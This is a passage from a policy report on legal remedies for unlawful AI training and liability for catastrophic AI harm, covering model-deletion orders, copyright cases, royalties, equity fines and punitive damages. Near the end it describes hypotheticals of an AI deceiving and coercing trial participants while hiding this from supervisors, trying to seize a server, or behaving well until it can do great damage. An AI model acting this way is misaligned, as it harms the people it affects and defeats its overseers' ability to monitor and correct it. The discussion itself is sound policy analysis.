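"Material" is also hard to define over several generations of models. Suppose 30% of the second model's training data comes from the first, and 30% of the third's comes from the second. Only 9% of the third model's data then descends from the first, but that 9% could be the source of its most valuable skill.

A settlement before any ruling would not trigger the presumption, and most of the cases in which companies have paid or deleted anything ended in settlements. Mukherjee and Chang's example, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, did reach a ruling. The court found that using Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival search tool was not fair use, and an appeals court agreed in September 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). If a judgment also endangered every later model, developers would have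 even more reason to settle first. A company that had distilled someone else's model would not have taken part in the original case, so it could presumably dispute the finding again.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley has warned that a strict rule of this kind could penalise valuable products that do not themselves infringe. Mukherjee and Chang reply that developers can rebut their presumption and that courts could limit a remedy to the tainted components. That seems a fair answer for a developer with good records, but a small company that built on someone else's model in good faith may be unable to prove where that model came from.

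### What it costs to rebuild later

Deletion orders usually let a company train a replacement on lawful data, and the replacement gets cheaper every year as developers find more efficient methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study which estimated that the computing needed for a given performance falls by a factor of roughly two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found a median factor of about ten a year, but its estimates ranged from two to 400, and it describes the method as quite unreliable. The table applies some of these rates to the $500 million model.

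| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Cost after two years | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $125 million | $63 million |
| 3 times | $56 million | $19 million |
| 6 times | $14 million | $2.3 million |
| 10 times | $5 million | $0.5 million |

The table leaves out the costs of salaries, failed experiments and lawful data, none of which falls at this rate. It also leaves out any fall in chip prices, which would reduce the cost further.

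Some researchers doubt the faster rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured progress came from methods that help mainly at large scale, so a developer rebuilding a smaller model might save less. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also rejects claims of exponential improvement, but it mentions a project that matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at one six-hundredth of the training cost. That means the cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year over about seven years, partly because hardware became cheaper. Even at that rate, rebuilding the $500 million model after three years would cost about $32 million.

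The developer might not have to rebuild the deleted model. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Three years after the violation, the developer could probably download a better model than the one it had to delete.

The old model is also worth much less by then. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the most advanced models rises 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a leading model today costs about 43 times as much to train as one from three years ago. Unless it also covers later models, a late deletion order therefore destroys only an outdated model that is cheap to replace.

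### Adding up what deletion takes

In the deterrence condition, r is the share of the gain that a court recovers. To see how deletion affects r, suppose unlawful data is worth $4 billion to a developer over several years. The split below is invented but follows the routes described above. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Part of the gain | Total | Taken by deleting the model after six months | Taken by deleting the model after three years | Taken by deleting the model and its successors after three years |
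|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved licence fees | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra profit from the model | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Extra profit from better successors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Staff knowledge | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Customers won early | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Recovered share r | | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Deletion after six months recovers 70% of the gain, because most of the profit is still to come and the developer has not yet used the model to build another. After three years, deletion recovers 5%. Extending the deletion order to successor models raises that to only 25%, because the developer has already earned part of the extra profit from them too.

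If the developer has a 0.9 chance of facing the order, deterrence requires a further penalty of about $1.6 billion with the early order, $4.2 billion with the late one and $3.4 billion if the late order also covers the successors. Any loss the order causes beyond the gain from the violation counts towards these amounts. Assuming that the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year, a lawful replacement might cost nearly $300 million after six months and $19 million after three years. After six months, the developer might also lose months of sales while training the replacement, but after three years it already has newer models to sell.

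If a court orders the successors deleted, the developer could lose every product it currently sells. That loss might be many times $4 billion and could deter the violation without any fine, even though r is only 0.25. The early order would also deter well, but a court would probably struggle to issue it in time. In Bartz and Clearview, the order came more than five years after the company first took the data.

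### How can a regulator check?

A regulator that orders deletion typically receives a sworn statement from the company, perhaps with a list of the files it destroyed. The regulator can use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, to check that they were the right files. If the company recorded the hash of its weights when it trained the model, an inspector can confirm that a file's hash matches before the company deletes it.

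The hash doesn't show whether other copies exist. The weights may also be in a backup, on a rented server or on an employee's drive, and changing a single number in the file changes its hash. Storage logs and interviews can uncover a copy but can't prove that none exists. The regulator mostly relies on the executive's fear of lying under oath and on the chance that an employee will report a hidden copy.

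Retraining leaves more evidence. Mukherjee and Chang propose that developers produce hashed lists of all training data, licences, a record of which checkpoint led to which, and the scripts needed to repeat the training. If these documents did not settle the matter, a neutral expert could examine the model in confidence and report only the conclusions. Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to show that certain works were not in its training data while keeping the rest secret. But proving that a particular book was absent would not necessarily rule out a paraphrase of it, or synthetic text from a model that had learned from it.

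Unlearning is the hardest to verify. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that passing a standard test does not show that the information is inaccessible. Another common check is meant to detect whether a particular text was in the training data, but on large language models it often does little better than guessing, according to research that Goel and colleagues cite. The most convincing check would compare the model with one retrained without the data, but a company that had already retrained its model would not need unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No suggest cheaper substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the data.

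Goel and colleagues' audit measures how much information about the removed data the old and new models share, so the auditor needs access to the old model, which the company has probably promised to destroy. A regulator that wants this evidence has to send its expert before the company deletes the old model and certifies the deletion.

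## Would a court destroy a large general-purpose model, and what could it order instead?

US copyright law expressly lets courts order the destruction of infringing goods, so copyright owners do not depend on the doubtful authority behind the FTC's deletion orders. Under section 503 of the Copyright Act, quoted in FindLaw's *Remedies for infringement*, a court that finds infringement may order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of unlawful copies and of the plates, moulds, master tapes and "other articles" that could be used to reproduce them. A court can also impound these items while the case is pending, according to GovInfo's *Remedies for infringement* (2001).

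The word "may" leaves the decision to the judge. An earlier version of the law mentioned only destruction. According to the official notes to the current version, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a court can instead have the goods sold, deliver them to the plaintiff or find another solution that avoids "needless waste". Delivering a language model to one newspaper would be strange, since the model also draws on the work of millions of other writers. But a judge who thought destruction wasteful could perhaps use the same flexibility to set conditions on the model's use.

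### The New York Times case

When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction, under section 503, of every GPT model, and any other language model or training set, that incorporates its articles. Other publishers have also sued, and together they assert claims over 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

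At the start of November 2026, the judge had not decided whether training on the articles was fair use. If it was fair use, it did not infringe copyright, and the court can't order the models destroyed on that ground. The US government supports the defendants, arguing that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The news organisations object that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

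Statutory damages are a severe threat in the case, in addition to destruction. If all 10.8 million works qualified, the total would be $8.1 billion at the usual minimum of $750 per work and $1.62 trillion at the maximum.

A court could also find only some of OpenAI's conduct unlawful. Rijo mentions a brief in support of neither side from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. A court that agreed could order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT uses web pages but let it keep the weights.

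### Do the weights contain copies?

A plaintiff could argue that the weights are themselves unlawful copies, or that, like a printing plate, they are an article for making unlawful copies. The second argument does not depend on what the weights contain, but it works only if the model can reproduce the plaintiff's text.

US courts have said little about either argument. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, which Meta won in June 2025, the judge did not analyse whether weights are copies, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out. An expert had tried to extract the plaintiffs' books from Meta's Llama models and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks.

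Utsunomiya and colleagues think that weights can meet the US definition of a copy, which requires a work to be fixed in a stable medium and perceptible to people, with a machine if necessary. Weights are a stable file, and researchers can sometimes extract training text from them even when a filter stops the chatbot from displaying it. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite *Micro Star v. FormGen*, in which an appeals court held that numerical files infringed copyright because they contained instructions a computer could use to recreate protected work. If they are right, adding a filter later does not stop the weights from being a copy. But their argument covers only works that someone can recover from the weights, and a model can learn from an article without storing it in recoverable form.

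A court in Munich accepted a similar argument in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA's lawyers obtained recognisable versions of the lyrics by asking the models simple questions, such as what a song's words were, with web search switched off. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance, according to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). The court concluded that the models contained copies, even if nobody could identify which weights held which song. It compared them to MP3 files, which discard part of a recording but still count as copies.

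The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in the chatbot's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also made OpenAI disclose its revenue from the infringement and held it liable for damages. It did not order OpenAI to destroy a model. One of the two models in the case was GPT-4, which OpenAI had withdrawn from ChatGPT in Germany six months earlier.

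It isn't obvious how OpenAI should comply. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters, licences or retraining for future versions. A filter would keep the lyrics out of the model's answers but not out of its weights, and the court treated storing them there as a separate infringement. A licence would solve both problems without changing the model. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

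In July 2026 the same Munich court went further and ordered the AI music generator Suno to stop storing six musical works in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany (PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*). GEMA had needed 176 identical prompts to get the disputed version of one song. Suno can appeal. Even if it loses, it could still earn money from the weights elsewhere, because the ban on offering the model applies only to Germany.

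A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached a very different result. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, but it still argued that Stability had imported an unlawful article, the model. Getty argued that the model was unlawful because making the weights in the UK would have infringed copyright, whether or not they contained any pictures (Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025)). The judge held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion does not store Getty's pictures (Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*).

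In December 2025, a judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). Winning might not achieve much, because Stability distributed weights in the UK only for the downloadable version of its model (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The web version runs on servers abroad, so it would presumably remain lawful.

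The two courts applied different laws to different facts, so their rulings don't flatly contradict each other. In Munich, the outputs matched the lyrics, whereas Getty did not try to show that the weights contained its pictures. But both rulings depend heavily on whether the model had memorised the plaintiff's work, which is a poor guide to what the developer gained. A model that can reproduce nine songs may be no more valuable for having been trained on them. Another developer might gain a great deal from training on ten million unlicensed articles. If it removed the duplicates first, it might face little risk of losing the model, because repetition seems to be a main cause of memorisation.

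### How much unlawful data is too much?

Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording requires a model to be destroyed no matter how little the unlawful data contributed to it, and whether or not the company knew the data was unlawful. He thinks courts can fix this without new legislation, because judges already weigh fairness when deciding whether to grant an injunction.

His test begins with how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is close to ordinary disgorgement. If not, deletion may still be appropriate, depending on three other factors:

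- **Culpability:** whether the developer knew or intended that its use of the data was unlawful.
- **Hardship:** how the harm to the plaintiff if the model survives compares with the harm to the developer and to other people if it does not.
- **Alternatives:** whether something narrower, such as further training, unlearning or a filter, would solve the problem.

The test clearly supports deleting a face-recognition model that a company trained entirely on photos it took from users by deception. The data provided nearly all the value, the company knew what it was doing, and few outsiders need the model. Under the same test, a court clearly should not delete a large language model because a few unlawful documents were included in its training data by accident. The case is harder when a developer knowingly pirates books that contribute 1% of a model's value and thousands of businesses have built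 products on the model. A judge would then have to weigh the developer's culpability against the hardship that deletion would cause, and the result depends on how much weight the judge gives each.

The alternatives need some scepticism too, since unlearning or a filter may protect the plaintiff while the developer keeps its gain.

Kaminski, reviewing the proposal in Jotwell, worries that measuring the data's share of a model's value would bring back the valuation disputes that deletion avoids. A proportionate remedy also deters less. In the earlier example of a violation that added $4 billion to a $20 billion model, a one-in-four chance of losing the whole model was enough to deter the developer. If the remedy takes only the $4 billion gain, the same chance of enforcement gives an expected cost of $1 billion, so the developer goes ahead.

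The culpability factor partly answers this objection. Deterrence matters most for developers that know they are breaking a rule and compare the penalty with the gain, and their models are the most likely to be destroyed under the test. But the factor would also give developers a reason not to ask where their data came from. A court could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though it would need evidence that the ignorance was deliberate.

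### A threat that a court may not carry out

In the same example, deletion deters only if the court orders it in more than 80% of the cases in which it finds the developer liable. If developers expect deletion in 10% of those cases, their expected loss is $0.5 billion, an eighth of the gain. If they expect an $8 billion fine in 90% of those cases, their expected loss is $1.8 billion. That is still less than the gain, but the milder penalty would deter more than deletion because developers would consider it much more likely.

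A US court would have reason to hesitate before destroying a widely used model, because doing so would hurt customers who did nothing wrong. Judges consider hardship and the public interest before granting a permanent injunction, under the four-part test that the Supreme Court applied to patents in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). Deletion therefore becomes less likely as more hospitals, banks and other businesses rely on the model. This protects the most commercially successful violations and gives a developer under investigation an incentive to sign up as many customers as it can.

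The Munich court applied the *eBay* test to Suno because some of the infringement took place in the United States, and it still granted the injunction. But the injunction only required Suno to stop using six works and to withdraw from one country. A judge asked to destroy the main product of a company with hundreds of millions of users would find the hardship to the company much more difficult to dismiss.

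Even a small chance that a court will order a model destroyed can raise a settlement. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance of losing a $20 billion model and expects to pay $50 million in damages either way. A trial would cost it $1.05 billion on average, before legal fees. The plaintiff would expect only the $50 million, because it gains nothing from the model's destruction. Both sides would do better with any settlement between those amounts than with a trial, so the threat could raise the payment to as much as 21 times the expected damages.

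Something similar happened to Research In Motion, which made the BlackBerry. A court awarded NTP, a patent-holding company, about $54 million in damages, but NTP also wanted an injunction that could have shut down most BlackBerry service in the United States. In 2006, Research In Motion paid $612.5 million to settle. Two months later, in *eBay*, Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that some patent owners used the threat of an injunction for undue leverage, especially when their invention was a small component of the product. Wilf-Townsend expects plaintiffs to use the threat of model deletion the same way, which could turn small claims into lawsuits that put the whole company at risk.

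When the threat of destroying a model raises the size of a settlement, it can make developers more careful, as a larger fine would, even if no court ever destroys a model. But a private plaintiff controls the threat and can drop it in exchange for money. If a model reveals personal information about millions of people, a few plaintiffs could accept a generous payment and leave the model running. The settlement over pirated books, for example, did not require Anthropic to delete any model.

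### Taking the profits

The most direct substitute for destroying a model is to make the developer hand over what it earned from the infringement. US copyright law makes this easier by placing most of the burden of proof on the infringer. The copyright owner only has to prove the infringer's revenue, and the infringer then has to prove its costs and which part of the profit came from something other than the copied work. Other plaintiffs can seek profits too, as California has done in its case against OpenAI over unsafe testing, but they may not have this advantage.

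Courts have divided profits this way before. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), a film company had copied part of a play. The Supreme Court approved an award of one-fifth of the film's profits because much of the film's success came from its stars and production. Nobody could calculate that fraction exactly, and the Court accepted a reasonable estimate.

Dividing the profits from a language model is harder because millions of works contribute to it and many of them are interchangeable. For example, a developer might copy two equally good news archives. A model trained on either one would earn $1 billion more than a model trained on neither, and adding the second would make no further difference. If a court measured each archive's contribution by the profit lost when only that archive is removed, it would attribute nothing to either, although together they brought in $1 billion.

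Economists can avoid this result with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every possible order in which the contributors could be added. Whichever archive comes first adds $1 billion and the other adds nothing, so each receives $500 million. For 10.8 million articles, testing even one order would mean training millions of models, and there are far too many orders to test. An expert would have to rely on approximations, which the other side's expert would dispute.

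The Shapley value may also overstate the developer's gain from the violation. Suppose the developer could have licensed one of the archives for $100 million. Its gain is then the $100 million it saved, plus the value of any time saved, not the $1 billion that the archives contributed. A court that took the whole $1 billion would deter much more strongly, but it would be taking more than the gain.

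Even if a court could divide the profits perfectly, it would recover nothing from a company that reports none. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court held that disgorgement in securities cases must not exceed net profits, so courts have to deduct legitimate expenses. Charles Liu and Xin Wang had raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors for a cancer-treatment centre and spent most of it on marketing and salaries. The lower courts had ordered them to give up almost the whole amount. The Supreme Court suggested that lease payments and medical equipment might qualify as legitimate expenses, but not expenses that were merely wrongful gains under another name.

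Chips, electricity and engineers' salaries look like legitimate expenses. If a developer spends $7 billion to train and run a model and earns $5 billion, a court that follows *Liu* may find no net profit to take, even though most of the developer's gain may be future income that investors expect.

### Charging a royalty

A court that refuses an injunction can let the infringer continue and set a running royalty, which is a payment for each future use or a percentage of future revenue. In *Paice v. Toyota*, a patent case about hybrid cars, a US court first set the rate at $25 per car. After an appeal, it raised the rate to about $98 for a Prius, partly because a company that has already lost in court is in a weaker bargaining position.

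Many copyright owners would prefer a royalty to the destruction of a model. GEMA wants Suno to pay licence fees for training and for the model's outputs, including users' later use of them, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. With a royalty, the court also doesn't have to estimate past profit, and customers can keep using the model. The payments rise if the model turns out to be more valuable than expected.

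The main weakness of a royalty at the market rate is that it only makes the developer pay what it should have paid from the start, and only if the owner sues and wins. If one infringer in four ends up paying, the royalty has to be at least four times the market rate to deter infringement, plus an allowance for revenue the developer earned before the judgment.

The court also has to choose which revenue the royalty applies to. If it covers only one model, the developer can move its customers to a successor, as it would probably do within a year or two anyway. If it covers successors, the parties have to trace which later models derive from the first. A percentage of the company's total revenue avoids tracing but charges the developer for products that may have nothing to do with the violation. Royalties to different owners also add up, so 50 groups that each win 1% would together take half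 of the revenue.

### Making the developer wait

A head-start injunction bars the developer from using a product for as long as lawful development would have taken. Such an order can also keep employees from using what they know. In *Integrated Cash Management v. Digital Transactions*, programmers left one software company for another and wrote similar products. The court prohibited the programs that contained the first company's secrets and, for six months, barred the programmers from helping to create new versions.

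For AI, this remedy is attractive because it addresses the time rivals lose, which a court can't restore by deleting a model. Suppose a developer skipped a four-month safety test and released its model four months early. Barring the developer from releasing its next model for four months would, in theory, give rivals that time back. Existing customers could keep using the old model, so the order would harm them much less than destruction would.

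A four-month ban may cost a developer more or less than it earned from a four-month lead at the time of the violation. Anthropic has grown so quickly that a ban in 2026 would cost it far more than a lead of the same length had earned the year before. In a slower market, the ban might cost less than the lead was worth, particularly if the developer had used the lead to win customers who then stayed. If the case takes five years, a court might also decide that rivals have long since caught up and no head start is left to cancel.

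Unless the order covers research, the developer can use the delay to train a better model and then release two improvements when the ban ends. A ban on internal use would prevent this, but a regulator can see a public release much more easily than an experiment on the company's own servers. The violation may also have harmed people other than rivals, and a delay does nothing for those whose private messages went into the training data.

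### Taking a share of the company

Clearview AI, the face-recognition company, did not have enough money to pay the people whose pictures it had scraped. Instead, a settlement that a court approved in 2025 gave them a claim to 23% of the company's value, worth about $52 million when investors valued the company at $225 million. The claimants get money if Clearview goes public, is sold or is liquidated, but they did not become shareholders. A court-appointed official can instead demand 17% of the company's revenue over a period ending in September 2027, or sell the claim to an investor.

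More than 20 state attorneys general objected, partly because the settlement did not restrict Clearview's business. The settlement also gave the people in the database a financial interest in the company's success, although many of them presumably wanted it to close. Their claim becomes more valuable if police forces buy more searches of their faces.

The law professor John Coffee proposed fines paid in company shares in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). He worried that cash fines couldn't deter some corporate crimes, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime and has a less than 10% chance of getting caught, no fine it could pay is large enough to deter it. Even when a company can pay a large enough fine, doing so may force it to dismiss workers who had no part in the crime.

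Under Coffee's proposal, the guilty company would issue new shares to a fund that compensates crime victims. The shares would be worth as much as the fine needed to deter the crime. The company would keep its cash, and existing shareholders would bear the cost because each would own a smaller part of the company. Managers with shares or options would lose too, and because the fund would hold a large block of shares, an outsider could more easily take over the company and replace them.

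Shares suit a gain that stays in the weights because their price depends on everything investors expect the company to earn, including income from the original model, its successors, the staff's knowledge and the customers it won early. They reach the developer's whole gain more easily than the other remedies discussed here, because the court does not have to trace each source of income or wait for it to produce a profit.

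A fine paid in shares also takes a portion of everything else the company owns. A 5% stake in a start-up with one unlawful model may be reasonable, but 5% of a conglomerate that also sells phones and advertising could be absurd. Coffee's version avoids this by fixing the dollar value of the shares instead of the percentage. But for a company like Anthropic, that differs little from a cash fine, because the company could sell the same number of shares to investors and pay with the proceeds. Fines in shares are more useful when investors will not put up money to pay a penalty, as seems to have been true of Clearview.

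A government that receives the shares has a conflict of interest, since stricter rules for the developer would lower the value of its investment. It could sell the shares at once or pass them to a fund that cannot vote them. The company might also issue more shares to other people later, reducing the victims' percentage unless the order protects them.

### One violation, four orders

Suppose a violation is worth $4 billion to a developer, and there is a one-in-four chance that a court will hold the developer liable. The court rules against it three years later, when the company is worth $300 billion and investors value its revenue over the next five years at $100 billion. Deleting the original model would then cost the company only $0.2 billion, because it has newer ones. Deleting the successors as well would cost $60 billion in lost sales and retraining.

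The table compares these orders with a 2% royalty on all revenue for five years and a 2% stake in the company. The probabilities in the third column are guesses at how likely a court would be to make each order. For simplicity, all amounts, including the gain, are in dollars at the date of the judgment.

| Order | Loss if the court makes the order | Chance of the order once the court finds liability | Expected loss at the time of the violation |
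|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the original model | $0.2 billion | 90% | $0.05 billion |
| Destroy the model and its successors | $60 billion | 5% | $0.75 billion |
| Royalty of 2% for five years | $2 billion | 80% | $0.4 billion |
| Stake of 2% | $6 billion | 60% | $0.9 billion |

All four remedies fall far short of the $4 billion gain. The stake comes closest. It takes only a tenth as much from the company as destroying every model would, but the court is twelve times as likely to order it. It also takes three times as much as a royalty at the same percentage, because the company's value includes what investors expect it to earn after the royalty ends.

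Destroying only the original model could not deter this violation, even if a court were certain to order it. Destroying its successors too would deter it if the chance of that order rose from 5% to more than 27%. At the probabilities in the table, the royalty would deter it only above 20%, and the stake only above about 9%, but a court would probably be less willing to order either at those levels.

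A 20% royalty might also do damage beyond its cost. A company with Anthropic's operating margin of 11% would lose money if it paid out a fifth of its revenue, so it would have to raise prices, cut costs or stop selling some products. A stake transfers about $27 billion from the shareholders without changing the profit on any sale, so it gives the developer no new reason to raise prices.

The stake works here because the company is worth far more than the violation. If the developer were worth $30 billion at the time of the judgment, the stake would have to be about 89%. If it were worth less than roughly $27 billion, even the entire company would not be enough.

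## Can liability deter work on dangerous capabilities?

Coffee worried that a company can't pay more than it has. That limit rarely protects the largest developers in a privacy or copyright case, but a model that can carry out cyberattacks or help someone design a pathogen could do more harm than any company could pay for.

### Harm larger than the company

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is deciding whether to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. That is about equivalent to a million deaths at $10 million each, roughly the value US regulators put on a life, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). The expected harm to society is $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth. It would therefore go ahead with the release if it stood to earn $2 billion.

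This is the judgment-proof problem, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in a 1986 article of that name. It also weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions. A test that halved the risk would save society $50 billion on average but save the developer only $500 million, so the developer would not spend $1 billion on it. Nor would the developer have a financial reason to care whether the harm might be $10 trillion or $20 trillion, since either would bankrupt it.

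The developer in this example takes account of only 1% of the harm it might cause. A company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was in November 2026, would take account of 15%, and a start-up worth $1 billion only 0.01%. A developer's worth also limits how large a gain from a violation liability can outweigh. If the developer pays only when the catastrophe happens, a 1% chance of losing everything outweighs a $4 billion gain only if the company is worth more than $400 billion.

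Bankruptcy would at least take the weights away from the developer, because creditors could have them sold along with its other assets. But the buyer would then have the model, and the victims, as creditors, would want it to sell for a high price.

Some harms would also prevent any court from collecting anything. The law professor Gabriel Weil told AXRP that these include human extinction and any disaster so disruptive that the legal system stops working. No fine is large enough to deter such harms, because the probability of enforcement would be zero.

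### Strict liability and near misses

Weil proposes two changes to US law. The first would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable, so that they pay for harm however careful they were. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

Under the ordinary rule, negligence, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil thinks this will be difficult when nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, because the victim can't point to a precaution that would have worked. He also thinks courts ask too narrow a question. After a driver in a large SUV hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy car or should have made the trip. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer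 ran the usual tests, but not whether the developer should have built the model.

Others have since supported strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would impose it on frontier developers. An article in Tech Policy Press also argues for strict liability, which would treat advanced AI like dynamite. Weil believes courts could adopt this rule themselves but probably won't.

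Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem, because the developer worth $100 billion still can't lose more than that. Weil's second change is meant to solve it by making developers pay punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the risk it took, while it still has the money and a court can still collect it.

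In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the hundred participants as punitive damages, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

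### Calculating the award

Punitive damages in this example are 200 times the ordinary damages. Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system.
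- CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total payable harm expected from the system.
- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. EA is the average of that measure over all the injuries.

In the drug trial, each participant suffered a hundredth of the total loss, and all the injuries were of the same kind, so the last fraction is 1.

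The last fraction matters when a system fails in several ways. Suppose the system also did $10 million of harm through ordinary dosing errors. Halving the harm from deception would halve the catastrophic risk, for an EP of 1. Halving the dosing errors would reduce that risk by only 10%, for an EP of 0.2. The average EP is 0.6. The deceived participants would share about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion, and the victims of dosing errors about $0.33 billion.

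Weil included this term to answer the objection, also raised in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that developers might eliminate the small harms that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil agrees that this could happen, and the term is supposed to make developers pay most for the failures most closely connected to the larger risk. But a developer that removed every small harm would still pay nothing, however dangerous its system remained.

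The award also depends on how CT is measured. Weil defines it as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did. Suppose the drug trial had only a one-in-ten chance of going wrong. A jury told to use the actual harm would then set the award far too low, because an award of $2 billion would cost the developer only $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it created. Using the expected harm of $1 million for CT raises the award to $20 billion and the average cost to $2 billion, as Weil intends.

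### Can a court do this?

A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and punitive damages would be proportional to that estimate. AI researchers disagree enormously about such risks. If one expert in the drug-trial case put the chance at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the damages would be $2 billion under the first estimate and $20 million under the second.

Weil suggests that researchers list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test whether it is capable of each one and how likely it would be to try. He also points out that a regulator needs a risk estimate to decide how strict a rule should be, and has to make it before any system has failed. He thinks juries can make large mistakes as long as they don't err consistently in one direction. That holds only if the developer can pay the full award. If a jury is as likely to award $200 billion as nothing,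 the average award is $100 billion, but a company worth $100 billion expects to lose only $50 billion.

Existing law is a more immediate obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil expects to be hard to prove in most AI cases. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits their size relative to ordinary damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times ordinary damages would be acceptable. Nine times the drug-trial damages is $90 million, less than 5% of the $2 billion.

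Weil answers that punitive damages are meant to deter when ordinary damages would not, which can be necessary even if nobody acted maliciously. He told AXRP that state courts would have to change their rules and the Supreme Court would have to accept the change, which he considers unlikely. Polinsky and Shavell made a similar economic argument long ago, and courts did not follow it. Weil is therefore more hopeful about legislation, which could remove the need to prove malice and warn developers in advance, though it would still have to comply with the Constitution.

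### What if the catastrophe comes first?

Weil's scheme also depends on the smaller harm coming first. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he explains that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount a company can insure. He told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion, which would put the limit at $10 trillion. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion.

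For liability to deter the developer worth $100 billion, there would have to be at least 100 near misses for every $10 trillion catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, a near miss has to be practically certain. Otherwise the necessary award is more than the company is worth, and the company is again judgment-proof.

Weil replies that developers only have to expect near misses for liability to deter them. If it does, they will take enough care to avoid near misses, and nobody will ever pay damages. He thinks some dangerous systems would reveal that they are dangerous, for example by trying to take control of a server and failing, or by pursuing a narrow goal without caring about being caught. But a capable system might behave well until it could do great damage. Weil accepts that if developers have good reason to expect no warning, liability will not deter them enough and other policies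 will be necessary.

### The case for negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) agrees with Weil that courts have an important role, but he thinks negligence is usually the better rule. Tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injuries, applies to new technologies before a legislature acts. Negligence also covers models that a company uses only internally, whereas the special rules for defective products generally require a sale.

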